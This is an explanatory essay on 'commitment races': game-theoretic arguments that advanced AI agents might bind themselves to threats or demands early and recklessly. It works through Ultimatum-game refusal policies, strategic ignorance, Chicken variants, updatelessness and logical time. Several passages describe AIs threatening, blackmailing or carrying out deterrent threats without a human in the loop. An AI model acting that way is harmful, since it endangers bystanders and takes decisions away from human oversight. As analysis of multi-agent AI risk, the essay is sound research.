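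Kokotajlo largely accepted Yudkowsky's objection for rational agents. Once someone has made an unfair demand, the responder would do better to accept it for certain than to risk getting nothing, so an agent that follows the policy isn't a narrow consequentialist. He said this was why he had confined his claim to narrow consequentialists. He worries that people might build such agents anyway, because experts asked to define rationality will, he said, give theories that are consequentialist in his narrow sense. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking from its surroundings while it is still immature.

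### Where the policy runs into difficulty

The responder needs to know what the other side would gain in order to work out how often to refuse. Samin advises a responder who knows nothing about the other agent's payoffs not to give in to the threat. This would protect her from opponents who want something from her and can foresee her refusal, but not from those who will carry out the threat regardless.

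The policy is also harder to apply when the other player can make another offer. If the responder judges each offer separately, a greedy player can start with an extreme demand and lower it a little after each refusal. The responder can prevent this by ignoring all later offers that are less than fair. But then the greedy player can demand nine dollars, which she accepts about half the time, and propose five each if she refuses. A commenter calculated that this gives the greedy player about seven dollars on average and leaves the responder with three. Samin suggests that she reject every opening offer from such a player, explain her policy, and apply it only to an offer she knows is final. The commenter replied that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as when their alternative turns out worse than they expected. A responder who can't tell these cases from bargaining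 tactics will either miss good deals or be open to exploitation.

Two agents can also follow the policy sincerely and still disagree about what is fair. Suppose A thinks it deserves six dollars of the ten, perhaps because it did more of the work, while B thinks five each is fair. When A proposes, it asks for six, and B refuses slightly more than one time in six. When B proposes, it asks for five. A thinks B deserves only four, so it refuses slightly more than one time in five. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but each refusal loses them the whole ten dollars.

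Yudkowsky's policy allows for honest mistakes, because a small difference in ideas of fairness leads to only a small chance of refusal. This is far better than a war over every disagreement. One of Samin's readers doubted that the policy would work as well outside the Ultimatum game. When agents bargain over many things at once, their ideas of fairness could differ so much that following the policy would be almost as bad as never giving in. They could reduce the losses by revising their ideas of fairness whenever others often refuse them, but then an opponent can exploit them again by refusing repeatedly to shift those ideas. Samin answers that an agent shouldn't revise its view towards anything asymmetric, but this gives little guidance to agents that disagree about whether their situation is symmetric.

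### Committing against the refusers

The policy deters opponents who adjust their demands to it. In a reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter under Kokotajlo's post asked what would happen if the opponent expected the responder to adjust instead. Such an opponent could check what the responder considers fair and commit to punishing her for every dollar by which her view differs from its own.

Suppose, for example, that A has already bound itself to demand six dollars from anyone who will certainly pay, and nine from anyone who follows Yudkowsky's policy. If B follows the policy, it accepts the demand for nine about 56 per cent of the time and expects 56 cents. If B gives up the policy, it gets four dollars. A narrow consequentialist that learned of A's commitment would give up the policy. The punishment also costs A very little, because the policy leaves A with just under five dollars whether it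 demands six or nine. (Yudkowsky has the responder shave slightly more off the probability for larger demands, so that A does a little worse by asking for nine, but the difference is small.)

B could have ruled this out by making its refusal known before A committed. But a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, commenting under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, argued that either side can fix its own strategy and leave the other to respond. The reasoning that supports a victim refusing whatever the threatener does also supports the threatener persisting whatever the victim does. The researcher thought that some differences between the two sides might favour victims, who could, for instance, cooperate with each other against threats, but that others might favour threateners. The researcher wasn't convinced that the differences favouring victims were strong enough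 to make the problem unimportant.

Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't expect smart agents to compete over who can be one step more sophisticated. If an opponent does play that way, he would refuse any offer below nine dollars, and no further step by the opponent could change his mind. The commenter answered that this refusal to reward sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, and asked why most superintelligences should share it. The refuser also loses money whenever the opponent doesn't back down.

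A similar dispute concerns opponents that don't reason at all. If an agent faces a rock with "$9" painted on it and takes that demand as fixed, it will settle for one dollar. This suggests that a player could gain by being as inflexible as the rock. Samin recommends treating the rock like any other player and accepting with a probability just under 5/9, so that nobody gains by becoming that inflexible. But as one reader pointed out, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill. Samin agrees, as long as nobody sent the boulder to make the driver swerve. The driver then has to know where the boulder came from, and anyone who wants to threaten drivers this way has a reason to make the boulder look natural.

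Kokotajlo defended refusing threats against the objection that it works only on opponents who adjust to it. Exploitation by definition benefits the exploiter, he said, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in. But he agreed that others might still harm such an agent if they had committed to doing so before they knew it would refuse. With enough such opponents, he thought, most or even all ways of resisting exploitation might do more harm than good. Another participant expected such commitments to be rare, because an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose to risk making one, but added that nobody knows what misaligned AIs might prefer.

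## Why learning about others' commitments can be dangerous

A narrow consequentialist gives in to a commitment it has learned of whenever fighting would leave it worse off. It can avoid giving in by not learning of the commitment. The third premise of the commitment race argument is that this ignorance can be useful, because learning about others can reduce an agent's bargaining power. This is puzzling because free information never makes someone worse off on average when their decision doesn't affect anyone else's.

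Take someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She can check the forecast and still do what she would have done anyway, so if she changes her mind, it is because the other choice now looks better. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is her payoff from action *a* in state *s*, then the average of the best payoffs is at least as high as the best of the average payoffs:

E[max *u*(*a*, *s*)] ≥ max E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

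On the left, she picks the action with the highest payoff after learning the state, and on the right she picks it before. The reasoning assumes that checking the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but the same assumption can fail when she is learning about another agent.

### Looking before committing

In the division of 100 units, suppose first that B has committed to 60 with probability *p* and that nothing A does can change B's behaviour. If A looks first, it takes 40 when B has committed and commits to 60 when B hasn't, so its expected payoff is 60(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 60 − 20*p* units. When *p* is one in ten, A expects 58 units if it looks and 49 if it doesn't, whether it commits or stays free.

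Now suppose B learns A's policy before making its own choice. If A plans to look at B's choice and then do whatever serves A best, B commits to 60 and A gets 40. If A has already committed to 60 without looking, B does best by not committing, and A gets 60.

| A's policy | A's payoff if B's behaviour is fixed (*p* = 0.1) | A's payoff if B responds to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then choose | 58 | 40 |
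| Commit to 60 without looking | 49 | 60 |
| Stay free without looking | 49 | 40 |

A's information is equally accurate in both cases. A loses in the second because B knows that A will look. If A could look in secret while B believed that A had committed blindly, A would still get 60 if B gave way, and would get 40 instead of minus 50 if B had committed. Looking also doesn't harm an agent that won't give in to what it sees. Someone who follows Yudkowsky's policy for the Ultimatum game can safely read every demand, because the policy already determines how often she will refuse it. Strategic ignorance, which means avoiding information that others would exploit you for having, is useful to agents that would give way if they knew.

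B can also commit without looking, and if both agents do so, both end at minus 50. If both look first and neither then commits, they split the prize evenly. These are the payoffs of the original game, with "look first" in place of "stay free". So the choice of whether to look is another game of Chicken, and A does better by refusing to look whenever it thinks the chance that B will refuse is below one in ten.

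Refusing to look is a commitment, and it works only if the other side learns of it in time. To be careful, A might first check whether B has refused to look. But this check is also a way of looking, so if B expects it, B can refuse first and leave A to give way. Adding further checks doesn't solve the problem, because B can anticipate those in the same way.

### Making oneself hard to threaten

People used ignorance as a bargaining tactic long before anyone worried about AI. Schelling (1980), in the reissue of *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that a threat has to be communicated, so someone who can't receive messages may deter it, even if everybody can see that he made himself unreachable on purpose. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't reach the family. Schelling suggested a perhaps impractical law requiring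 the immediate confinement of a victim's friends and relatives, which would make kidnapping unprofitable.

A potential victim has to become unreachable before the threatener commits. If he does so afterwards, he only misses his chance to comply. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance might be the best defence, since it can be more convincing than feigned ignorance. But if the threatener is not convinced and commits anyway, both sides lose. Unreliable communication makes this outcome more likely, because each side may commit without knowing that the other already has.

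Schelling also tried the tactic informally on a small sample. He asked people to imagine that two parachutists, A and B, had landed in different places, had to meet, and disliked walking. In one version, only A had been told where the other had landed, and both knew this. Most people playing B stayed where they were, while nearly all those playing A walked the whole way. B would be even better off with a radio that could transmit but not receive. He could announce that he was waiting on his hill and that his receiver was broken, and A could not argue with him.

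The respondents did not have to walk anywhere themselves, but they saw that the better-informed parachutist would have to move. If both parachutists know that breaking a receiver can force the other to walk, each can break his own and wait on a separate hill for the other to come. A sceptical reader of Schelling also worried that someone who tries to break only his receiver may break the transmitter too, so that nobody hears him announce his position.

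In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) called this kind of danger a commitment hazard, which he defined as a risk that obtaining some information will weaken one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. In one of his examples, a blackmailer has no hold over someone until she learns that he has compromising material about her. In another, a game theorist playing Chicken has himself blindfolded, so that he can't tell how far away the other car is and can't reliably swerve at the last moment. His opponent, if rational, then gives way. Bostrom didn't try to estimate how common or serious such hazards are.

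One of Bostrom's footnotes describes a subtler case, in which a state weakens its own threat by learning about itself. Few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute, but a state might credibly threaten to create a crisis that could get out of hand. The threat works partly because nobody, including the state's own leaders, is sure how those leaders would behave in the crisis. Suppose the leaders find out, and their rival learns only that they have found out, not how they would behave. The rival can reason that the leaders would be less likely to threaten a crisis if they knew it would end in war. If they do make the threat, they probably know that the crisis won't escalate, so the rival has less reason to yield.

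### When knowledge hurts both sides

Information can leave both players worse off even when nobody makes a threat. Bostrom mentions the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation can unravel once the players know how many rounds there will be.

Suppose each player gets 3 points in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is a nine in ten chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. Each player cooperates until the other betrays, and betrays from then on. A player who betrays gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 in each later round, of which there are nine on average. Both players therefore do better if they keep cooperating, and each expects 30 points.

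If someone tells both players in advance exactly how many rounds there will be, both betray in the last round because neither has any future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the second-to-last round protects nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If each player is certain that the other will follow this reasoning all the way, both betray from the first round and each expects only 10 points. The announcement was true and they gave up no points to get it, but it leaves each of them 20 points worse off on average.

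If only one player had learned the number, without the others knowing, she could have cooperated until the last round and then betrayed, with an expected score of 32 points. So here too it matters whether others know what a player knows.

These two players would do well to agree to leave the announcement unread, because shared ignorance gives them their best joint outcome. But ignorance is safe for both sides only if neither uses it to take a tougher position. In the division of 100 units, two agents that each use it to demand more get their worst outcome.

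### The blindfold exchange

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that agents could avoid commitment races by refusing to learn what others have committed to. A commitment works only on someone who knows about it, so the other side can defeat it by not finding out. If a driver in Chicken might throw out her steering wheel, her opponent can put on a blindfold. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel.

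The commenter then proposed giving the blindfolded driver a laser scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. She could react to the other driver's steering but still couldn't see whether the other car had a steering wheel. If both drivers had this equipment, they would be playing ordinary Chicken again, without the incentive to disable their own cars.

Kokotajlo asked why anyone would want the scanner. A driver with a scanner will swerve when she finds that the other driver doesn't have one, so she loses to a driver with only a blindfold. The better equipment depends on what she expects the other driver to bring. If two drivers each expect the other to bring a scanner, both could leave theirs behind and crash. Kokotajlo concluded that Chicken is still a commitment race when the drivers can choose blindfolds and scanners.

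The commenter replied that a blindfolded driver can still swerve, but she has to rely on what she believed beforehand. A scanner gives her more information and might save her from a crash. Leaving it off helps only if the other driver knows it is off, which again requires communication.

The commenter was right that a blindfold alone doesn't commit the driver to going straight. In the bargaining example, if A can't see whether B has committed and thinks there is a 30% chance that it has, A expects 27 units from committing and 47 from staying free, so it stays free. If B knows this, it can commit and take 60 units. Blindness therefore helps A only if A was already confident enough to make the demand.

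But Kokotajlo was right that a confident blindfolded driver beats one with a scanner. The driver with the scanner sees that the other car is still coming straight and swerves, even without ever learning about the blindfold. So a scanner protects its owner from a crash but makes its owner lose to anyone who keeps going straight, just as B has to choose between 40 and minus 50.

The commenter's argument also fits Chicken better than it fits bargaining, because the drivers can finish their game without communicating, while bargainers must hear each other's terms to make a deal. B can avoid learning about A's commitment for a while, but will hear the demand for 60 once they start to negotiate, and refusing to listen even then would prevent a deal.

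The two also disagreed about agents that learn about each other by simulation. The commenter thought either agent could cut off communication by choosing not to simulate the other. Kokotajlo answered that this cuts it off in only one direction, because the others can still see the agent. In effect, the agent has committed itself to acting on its prior beliefs, in the hope that others will notice and adjust.

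### Postponing some thoughts

Kokotajlo later suggested that agents use ignorance more selectively. An agent that keeps thinking about everything may discover what others have committed to and then give in to agents that predicted this, but one that stops thinking and binds itself too early may adopt a foolish commitment. To avoid both dangers, an agent could make a cautious change to itself early on, so that it put off thinking about what particular adversaries were likely to commit to but kept thinking about commitment races and cooperation in general. Once it had found and adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties, it could lift the restriction. Kokotajlo thought things might mostly work out if agents did this before they learned too much about each other.

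This change commits the agent to much less than a demand for 60 would. The agent can still revise its ideas about fairness, or decide that it wants less than it first thought.

But A will have to look eventually. If B expects A to look and then give in, B can commit in the meantime, and A will still end up with 40. Waiting helps only if A uses the time to become an agent that doesn't give in to such demands and B can foresee this before committing.

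An agent following this proposal can often tell which outside messages to avoid without reading them, because it can sort them by sender or subject. Jurors, for example, can avoid newspapers during a trial without knowing what's in them. Schelling gives a similar example in *An Essay on Bargaining*. If a country's negotiators have instructions to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars, and can't take notice of anything else, the other side can't use those talks to threaten them over a third tariff, even if the negotiators don't know what the threat would have been.

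An agent would have to apply a rule like this to everyone. If A leaves unopened only the messages it suspects contain a demand, it has already raised its estimate that their senders have committed. Once its estimate for B passes one in ten, A will back down even if it never opens B's message. A therefore needs to adopt the rule before it has reason to suspect anyone in particular.

Thoughts are harder to sort in this way than messages, because an agent often can't tell where a line of reasoning will lead. For example, a general theory of bargaining that A develops for its own use also applies to B. If A works out the best demand for an agent in its own position, and B is in much the same position, A has learned something about what B will demand.

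Kokotajlo described a similar difficulty when a reader proposed commitments with built-in exceptions. He replied that an agent may accidentally realise, while deciding which exceptions to include, that a certain type of opponent will threaten it whatever it does. If the agent is a coward in his sense, it will then give in by making an exception for that type. A designer might try to prevent this by having a separate part of the system do the dangerous thinking and pass on only safe conclusions. But if that part can advise the agent to give in, an opponent can exploit the agent through it.

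Ignorance is also hard to prove to others. As the bargaining example showed, A would like to look secretly while B believes that A hasn't looked. B knows this, so it has reason to distrust any claim of ignorance it can't verify. An AI system could perhaps let others examine records of what it had read, but showing that it had never reached a particular conclusion would be much harder.

### When both sides have something to lose

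A race can start only if learning about the others' commitments harms every party, as in the bargaining example. Each party must lose bargaining power if the others know that it will look at their commitments and then do whatever serves it best. If only one party is harmed in this way, it may do badly, but nobody has a reason to race against it.

Suppose B is so strong that fighting A would still leave B with 60 units. Learning about A's commitments then can't hurt B, because B can get 60 whatever A has done. A has no reason to commit to demanding 60, since B would fight and A would end up with minus 50. A therefore settles for 40, and there is no race or war.

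Agents whose interests coincide have no reason to avoid learning about each other's commitments. Two drivers who only want to keep to the same side of the road are both better off if one learns which side the other has chosen. Agents are most likely to have a reason to avoid this information when they want different outcomes and are of similar strength, so that each can hurt the other enough to make it give way.

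## Why the race pulls commitments earlier than anyone would choose together

An agent that gives way to every commitment it learns of has a reason to make its own before it learns of any. But the sooner it commits, the less it has worked out about bargaining, the agents it will meet and what it wants from them. Kokotajlo, replying to a reader of his post, described this as a balance, since an agent that commits too soon may do something foolish out of ignorance and one that waits too long may lack the right commitment when it needs one.

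In Kokotajlo's account, a commitment race is a collective action problem in which each agent gains by committing much sooner than would be best for all of them if they could coordinate. A commitment is therefore premature if every agent would have preferred that they all wait, not just because another year of thought would have improved it.

*The Commitment Races problem* argues that the wish to commit first may lead an advanced AI to commit while it is still less wise than a human reader in some way that matters. It could then make a disastrous commitment even though the reader can see the disaster coming. This is a reply to the obvious objection that an advanced AI wouldn't be so stupid. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game.

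### The centipede game

Players A and B take turns with two piles of coins, one with four coins and the other with one. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pile or pass. Taking it ends the game and leaves the smaller pile to the other player. Passing doubles both piles and gives the other player the next turn. If nobody has taken a pile after four turns, the piles double once more and A gets the larger one.

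| Game ends when | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes on turn 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B takes on turn 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A takes on turn 3 | 16 | 4 |
| B takes on turn 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody takes | 64 | 16 |

On turn 4, B takes 32 coins because passing would leave B with only 16. A can foresee this, so A takes 16 coins on turn 3 rather than end up with 8. B can foresee that and takes 8 coins on turn 2, so A takes 4 coins on turn 1. Together they get five coins, although they could have had 80 by always passing.

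In Kokotajlo's comparison, passing stands for thinking a little longer, and taking the pile stands for committing. The agents would gain collectively by first learning more about the world and each other, but each gains individually by committing before the other does.

The centipede game differs from a commitment race in two ways. In the centipede game, only one player can take the larger pile, and the other sees it happen, so the worst result is a small payoff. In a commitment race, both agents can commit without knowing that the other has, and then they fight. The centipede game also unravels only if each player is nearly sure that the other will take the larger pile at the next turn. If A thinks the chance that B will pass on turn 2 is better than one in seven, A does better to pass on turn 1 and hope to take 16 coins later. A little trust is therefore enough to keep the game going for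 a while, but in some commitment races an agent does better by moving earlier whatever the other agent does.

### An illustration with five stages of thought

The figures in this example are invented. Two agents will each commit at one of five stages of thought. An agent that commits at stage five, after the most thought, has a 1 per cent chance of disaster from its commitment. That chance doubles with each earlier stage, reaching 16 per cent at stage one. An agent loses 100 units in a disaster. For each stage by which an agent commits ahead of the other, it takes 10 units from the other.

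Suppose both agents plan to commit at stage five. Either can gain 10 units by moving to stage four, while the added risk brings an expected loss of only 1 unit. Each of the next three steps also gains 10 units, with expected losses of 2, 4 and 8 units. Each step leaves an agent better off, whatever the other does, so both end at stage one. Neither is ahead of the other, but each now faces a 16 per cent risk of disaster instead of 1 per cent.

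If a disaster means a loss of 2,000 units, the first step loses an agent 20 units and gains it only 10, so neither agent moves. The table includes cases in between.

| Cost of a disaster | Cost of each step earlier, from stage five | Both agents commit at | Risk each runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | stage one | 16% |
| 200 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | stage two | 8% |
| 400 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | stage three | 4% |
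| 800 | 8, 16, 32, 64 | stage four | 2% |
| 2,000 | 20, 40, 80, 160 | stage five | 1% |

Agents that judge the risk correctly and bear the whole loss therefore race least when a disaster would be worst. This is a problem for the commitment race argument, because its fourth premise explains why such agents would take risks they would both rather avoid, but not why they would do so when the possible loss is far larger than anything they could win.

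Agents race into a catastrophe only if they misjudge the risk or discount the loss. Suppose each agent would lose 2,000 units in a disaster, but both think the risks are a twentieth of their true size. They will expect to lose only 1, 2, 4 and 8 units from the four steps, so they will take all of them. Each then loses 320 units on average and gains nothing. An agent may also discount the loss because most of it falls on others. Suppose a disaster would lose the agent 100 units and bystanders 1,900. An agent that cares only about itself will then go all the way to stage one.

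Unusual preferences can have the same effect. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that conflict can happen even when it harms everyone involved. Agents that are uncertain about each other may find the risk worth taking if their preferences or prior beliefs are extreme enough. In the illustration, an agent that valued each stage of lead at 200 units instead of 10 would race to stage one even if it would lose 2,000 units in a disaster.

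So the fourth premise leads to catastrophe only when combined with the sixth, that agents may gain the power to commit before they have the judgement to use it well. Whether AI systems do misjudge such risks is an empirical question, but there is a reason to expect it, because an agent deciding whether to commit at stage one has only a stage-one understanding of the danger. A cautious agent could allow for this by assuming the risk is higher than it looks and waiting longer.

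The two agents could also agree to wait. When a disaster costs 100 units, this would save each of them 15 units on average. But each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement, since an agent could still gain nine units by secretly moving to stage four. They would also still have to decide how to divide whatever they are bargaining over. DiGiovanni points out that agents that have solved a collective action problem may still have a bargaining problem, because each can insist on a different outcome among those that waste nothing.

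### Whether agents need to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* denies that time pressure forces agents to commit rashly. It considers superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that bargain by simulating each other. According to the post, such an agent has only two deadlines. It must commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has used so much computing power on its decision that the other side can't simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, because the agent chooses when to read the other side's commitment and can think for a very long time first.

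On 13 April 2025, the day after publishing the post, its author became less sure that the solution works and put the chance at 75 per cent. The argument assumes that each side can think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other can threaten it.

Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the solution. An opponent that commits early, without knowing that this will benefit it, still wins if agents yield to any opponent that made itself immovable before it could have known they would yield. Agents might make this exception because it seems harmless, since it can't encourage anyone to become immovable. The author still thought the solution might limit the damage when the two sides' demands overlap only slightly.

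AI systems in the same world have less control over their deadlines, because news of a rival's commitment can reach them before they ask for it. One side can also impose a deadline on the other. A reader of Kokotajlo's post imagined an AI haggling over a used car and declaring the deal off if the other side thinks for more than ten computing cycles. The other side can then give only an answer it prepared in advance. Another reader pointed out that salespeople already do this with offers that expire when the customer goes home to think.

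### What flexibility is worth

One of Kokotajlo's readers expected agents that can really bind themselves to hesitate more than people do, because they would be giving up valuable flexibility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives an example of why that flexibility matters. A false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system could be disastrous if an AI carries out deterrent threats with no human in the loop.

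In the illustration, committing earlier also means losing the value of flexibility. Suppose a disaster is a loss of 100 units and keeping one's options open for another stage is worth 3. The successive steps toward earlier commitment then carry losses of 4, 5, 7 and 11 units, so both agents stop at stage two instead of stage one. Flexibility would have to be worth more than 9 units a stage to keep them at stage five. It therefore delays commitment, but it prevents the race only if it is worth nearly as much as the lead the agents are competing for.

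The reader also argued that the race is one of knowledge and understanding rather than time. An agent that better predicts the consequences of its commitments gives up less to make the best ones, so more powerful agents will usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters but disagreed that more of it always brings more power, because an ignorant agent that commits to war unless it gets its way will still beat a better-informed coward who foresees the commitment.

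### Committing to a general policy

An agent might try to combine the advantages of early and late commitment by binding itself to something general and working out the details later. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested committing to be the sort of agent that always works out the best game theory and follows it. For example, the agent could resolve never to give in to bullying, using its current best guess about what counts as bullying, and leave room for considerations it hasn't thought of yet.

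Kokotajlo thought such proposals were pretty good and resembled the ones he favoured. But he said there was reason to suspect undiscovered flaws, and that people would still have to make sure their AI followed the policy. The reader also had doubts. Earlier that year, a deal had fallen through because the reader was slightly too late in understanding the principles behind a proposed way of coordinating.

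Another reader thought updatelessness already solved the problem. When an updateless agent is blackmailed, it does what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation beforehand with its present intelligence. It therefore doesn't need to make commitments early in life, when it is less intelligent.

Kokotajlo replied that it is unclear what the imagined earlier self is supposed to know. If it has too much of the agent's present knowledge, it knows that threats are likely and commits to giving in, so the policy offers no protection. If it has too little, it makes commitments that look stupid in retrospect. He recalled several attempts to specify what it should know, all of which had failed in different ways.

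One commenter proposed that an agent commit only to a method of bargaining. It would agree with each future partner on a model of the world, then apply a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one division as the reasonable one. The agent could keep learning, because the agreement would depend on what both sides believed when they met. The commenter acknowledged that agents would still have to settle which solutions to accept. Kokotajlo wondered how such an agent would treat agents that were cooperative but didn't want to agree on a model.

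*Open-minded updatelessness* describes an agent that revises its policy when it becomes aware of new possibilities. Alice plays Chicken against an opponent that predicts her perfectly and moves first. She loses nothing if only the opponent swerves, 1 unit if only she swerves, and 10 units in a crash. Her policy is to drive straight whatever happens. A normal opponent foresees this and swerves.

But Alice has never thought of a "crazy" opponent that drives straight regardless of her policy. If she sees her opponent drive straight, she thinks of this possibility and asks what policy she should have chosen at the outset had she been aware of it. If she should have put the chance of a crazy opponent above one in ten, the answer is to swerve.

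Reconsidering saves Alice from crashing into a crazy opponent, but a normal opponent can take advantage of it by driving straight, because it predicts that she will then think of the crazy type and swerve. Alice loses 1 unit to this normal opponent and would have lost nothing if she had refused to reconsider. But if she never reconsiders, she loses 10 units whenever the opponent is crazy.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, who wrote the post, show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best given its new awareness and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would choose the best policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent. They add that an open-minded agent might want to stop being open-minded, for instance if others found a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The agent would then have a reason to settle the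 details of its policy early as well.

### Committing with exceptions

Early commitments may go wrong because the agent misunderstood the world. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that an agent could make its commitments conditional on the information it has now, which would give other agents a reason to correct its mistakes. The reader thought that a commitment is just predictable behaviour, which can allow for new information, and that people were wrongly treating commitments as inescapable.

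Kokotajlo answered that the agent still has to decide which conditional commitment to make. If it resolves to retaliate except in certain cases, it has to list those cases, and thinking of all the right ones may take a very long time. The race cuts this thinking short. An agent can write a general exception for "anything I have overlooked", but it has to decide later what qualifies, and an opponent can try to influence that decision.

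DiGiovanni is more optimistic that conditional commitments can handle basic contingencies that a hasty agent would miss. But each agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on what the others decide, which can lead to incompatible demands.

Suppose A demands 60 of the 100 units, with an escape clause that drops the demand if B has made an incompatible one. If B demands 60 with the same clause, both drop their demands and split the prize evenly. If B's demand for 60 is firm, A settles for 40. If both demands are firm, they fight. This is the original game of Chicken with the escape clause in place of staying free, so A again does better to make a firm demand if it thinks there is less than a one-in-ten chance that B's demand is firm. The AI in DiGiovanni's agenda that refuses to add an escape clause acts on the same incentive. Still, a demand with an escape clause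 is better for A than no demand, because A gets 60 if B hasn't committed.

Boomerang, the protocol that Jesse Clifton's trainee proposed, uses a compulsory delay to give everyone the same chance to reconsider. The delay starts when an agent registers its commitment on a shared system, such as the Ethereum network. Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel in a game of Chicken and Bob, who hasn't noticed, throws out his a second later. A minute after each throw, the wheel flies back and its owner can catch it. Each driver submits a sealed decision before then, and only Bob, who committed later, can make his decision depend on Alice's. He can choose to take back his wheel if she doesn't take back hers, and they avoid the crash. The protocol's author admits that a delay creates new races. For example, sealing a decision immediately hints that an agent won't back down, so agents may race to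 seal theirs. The author suggests forbidding this until part of the delay has passed, which would leave only the race to register first. The author thinks the hardest part is stopping agents from making the forbidden commitments elsewhere, and one commenter expected that an agent in the lead would bind itself irrevocably by other means.

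## Races between agents that model each other's reasoning

The Boomerang protocol records when each agent registers its commitment, so everyone can tell whose came first. These times are less useful when agents predict each other's choices, because the advantage of moving first then depends on whose reasoning depends on whose conclusions. If A correctly predicts on Monday that B will commit on Friday to demanding 60, A has to decide on Monday how to respond. If B settles on 60 because it expects A to predict this and give way, B gets the advantage of moving first even though it moves last.

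### Logical time

Some decision theorists call this order logical time. Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) explains it with a chess player considering moving her bishop. She plays out the game in her head, finds that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on how the imagined game ended, so she is logically later than that game. Similarly, an agent that predicts someone's choice and acts on the prediction is logically later than the choice, even if the other person hasn't made it yet.

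Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore competing to be logically later. Demski points out that this isn't always wise, because in games like Chicken you want, in a sense, to be earlier. A driver who predicts that the other car will go straight can only swerve or crash.

He offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. One problem is that agents may not agree on the order. We could say that facts with shorter proofs come earlier, but stronger axioms can make a long proof short. If one agent can search through very long proofs and another has stronger axioms, which of them is later depends on the measure. A reader of the post asked when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. In a commitment race they may have the opposite incentive, since each agent gains if the others accept an order that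 puts it first.

The post's title refers to the idea that an agent can treat simpler versions of a game as earlier rounds of it. These include the same game between players who have had less time to think, and the agent can use them to forecast how the game will go. Two agents that do this can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, as people often do when they play it repeatedly. But players can also sustain very bad outcomes in repeated games, and each has a reason to teach the other as well as learn from it. Demski mentions a learner that tries going straight in Chicken to see whether the other player learns to swerve. If both players try this and neither learns to swerve, they crash.

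### When more computing power makes an agent worse off

A variant of Newcomb's problem gives the clearest example of the advantage of being logically earlier. In the original problem, an agent sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take both or only the closed one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

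People usually imagine that the predictor is far more powerful than the agent. Gary Drescher described a version, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor.

1. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. But it knows how the agent makes decisions, and it knows that the agent can simulate the predictor.
2. The agent runs this simulation and finds out what the predictor has predicted.
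3. The agent now treats the prediction as settled. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because the agent would take both boxes whichever prediction it found. So the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

The agent's simulation was accurate, but the agent gets only $1,000. A simpler agent that always took only the closed box would get $1 million, provided the predictor knew this about it.

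The same reasoning produces the "stupid winners" that troubled Dai in 2009. Suppose two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total ten dollars or less, each player gets what they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on five dollars each. But a person playing against a superintelligence could write down nine dollars, expecting it to predict this and write down one.

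One critic objected that these stories assume the weaker player is like a rock, with a fixed move. If a problem stipulates that the prediction is "both boxes" or that the demand is nine dollars, it isn't surprising that the other player has to accept it. Dai answered thirteen years later that the weaker player is reasoning. The person demands nine dollars because the opponent will work out any demand and then choose the best response to it, and would make a different demand of an opponent known to decide differently. Dai's answer seems right, and it explains why the problem matters for commitment races. B demands 60 because of how A makes decisions, even though the demand looks like a fixed fact to A.

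Computing power alone isn't enough to cause the loss. In a formal version where the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor, the agent can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, so it knows that the prediction will match whatever it does. It takes only the closed box and gets the million. In another version, due to Vladimir Slepnev, the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent can search through longer proofs, but it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. It therefore doesn't recognise that the prediction depends on its choice, and it loses by taking both boxes.

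Another participant in these discussions asked why the agent couldn't just decide not to simulate the predictor. Slepnev replied that the decision theories people had formalised at the time did not include a concept of "stop thinking". To use this solution, an agent has to choose how to act before it has thought through everything it could.

### Why updateless choice resembles many commitments at once

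Before it finds out the prediction, an updateless agent compares taking one box whatever it learns with taking both. The first policy looks better, so the agent adopts it and keeps to it after running the simulation.

An ordinary commitment covers one or a few situations, but a policy covers every observation the agent might make. Suppose A believes early on that some agents will predict its demands and give in, while others have already committed to demanding 60. Given these beliefs, A's best policy is to demand 60 from the first group and accept 40 from the second. If A becomes updateless at this point, its early beliefs determine how it will treat every agent it might meet. Kokotajlo described such an agent as still both a bully and a coward. It makes demands of agents that will simulate it later, and gives in to agents that, by its early beliefs, had already committed to their demands.

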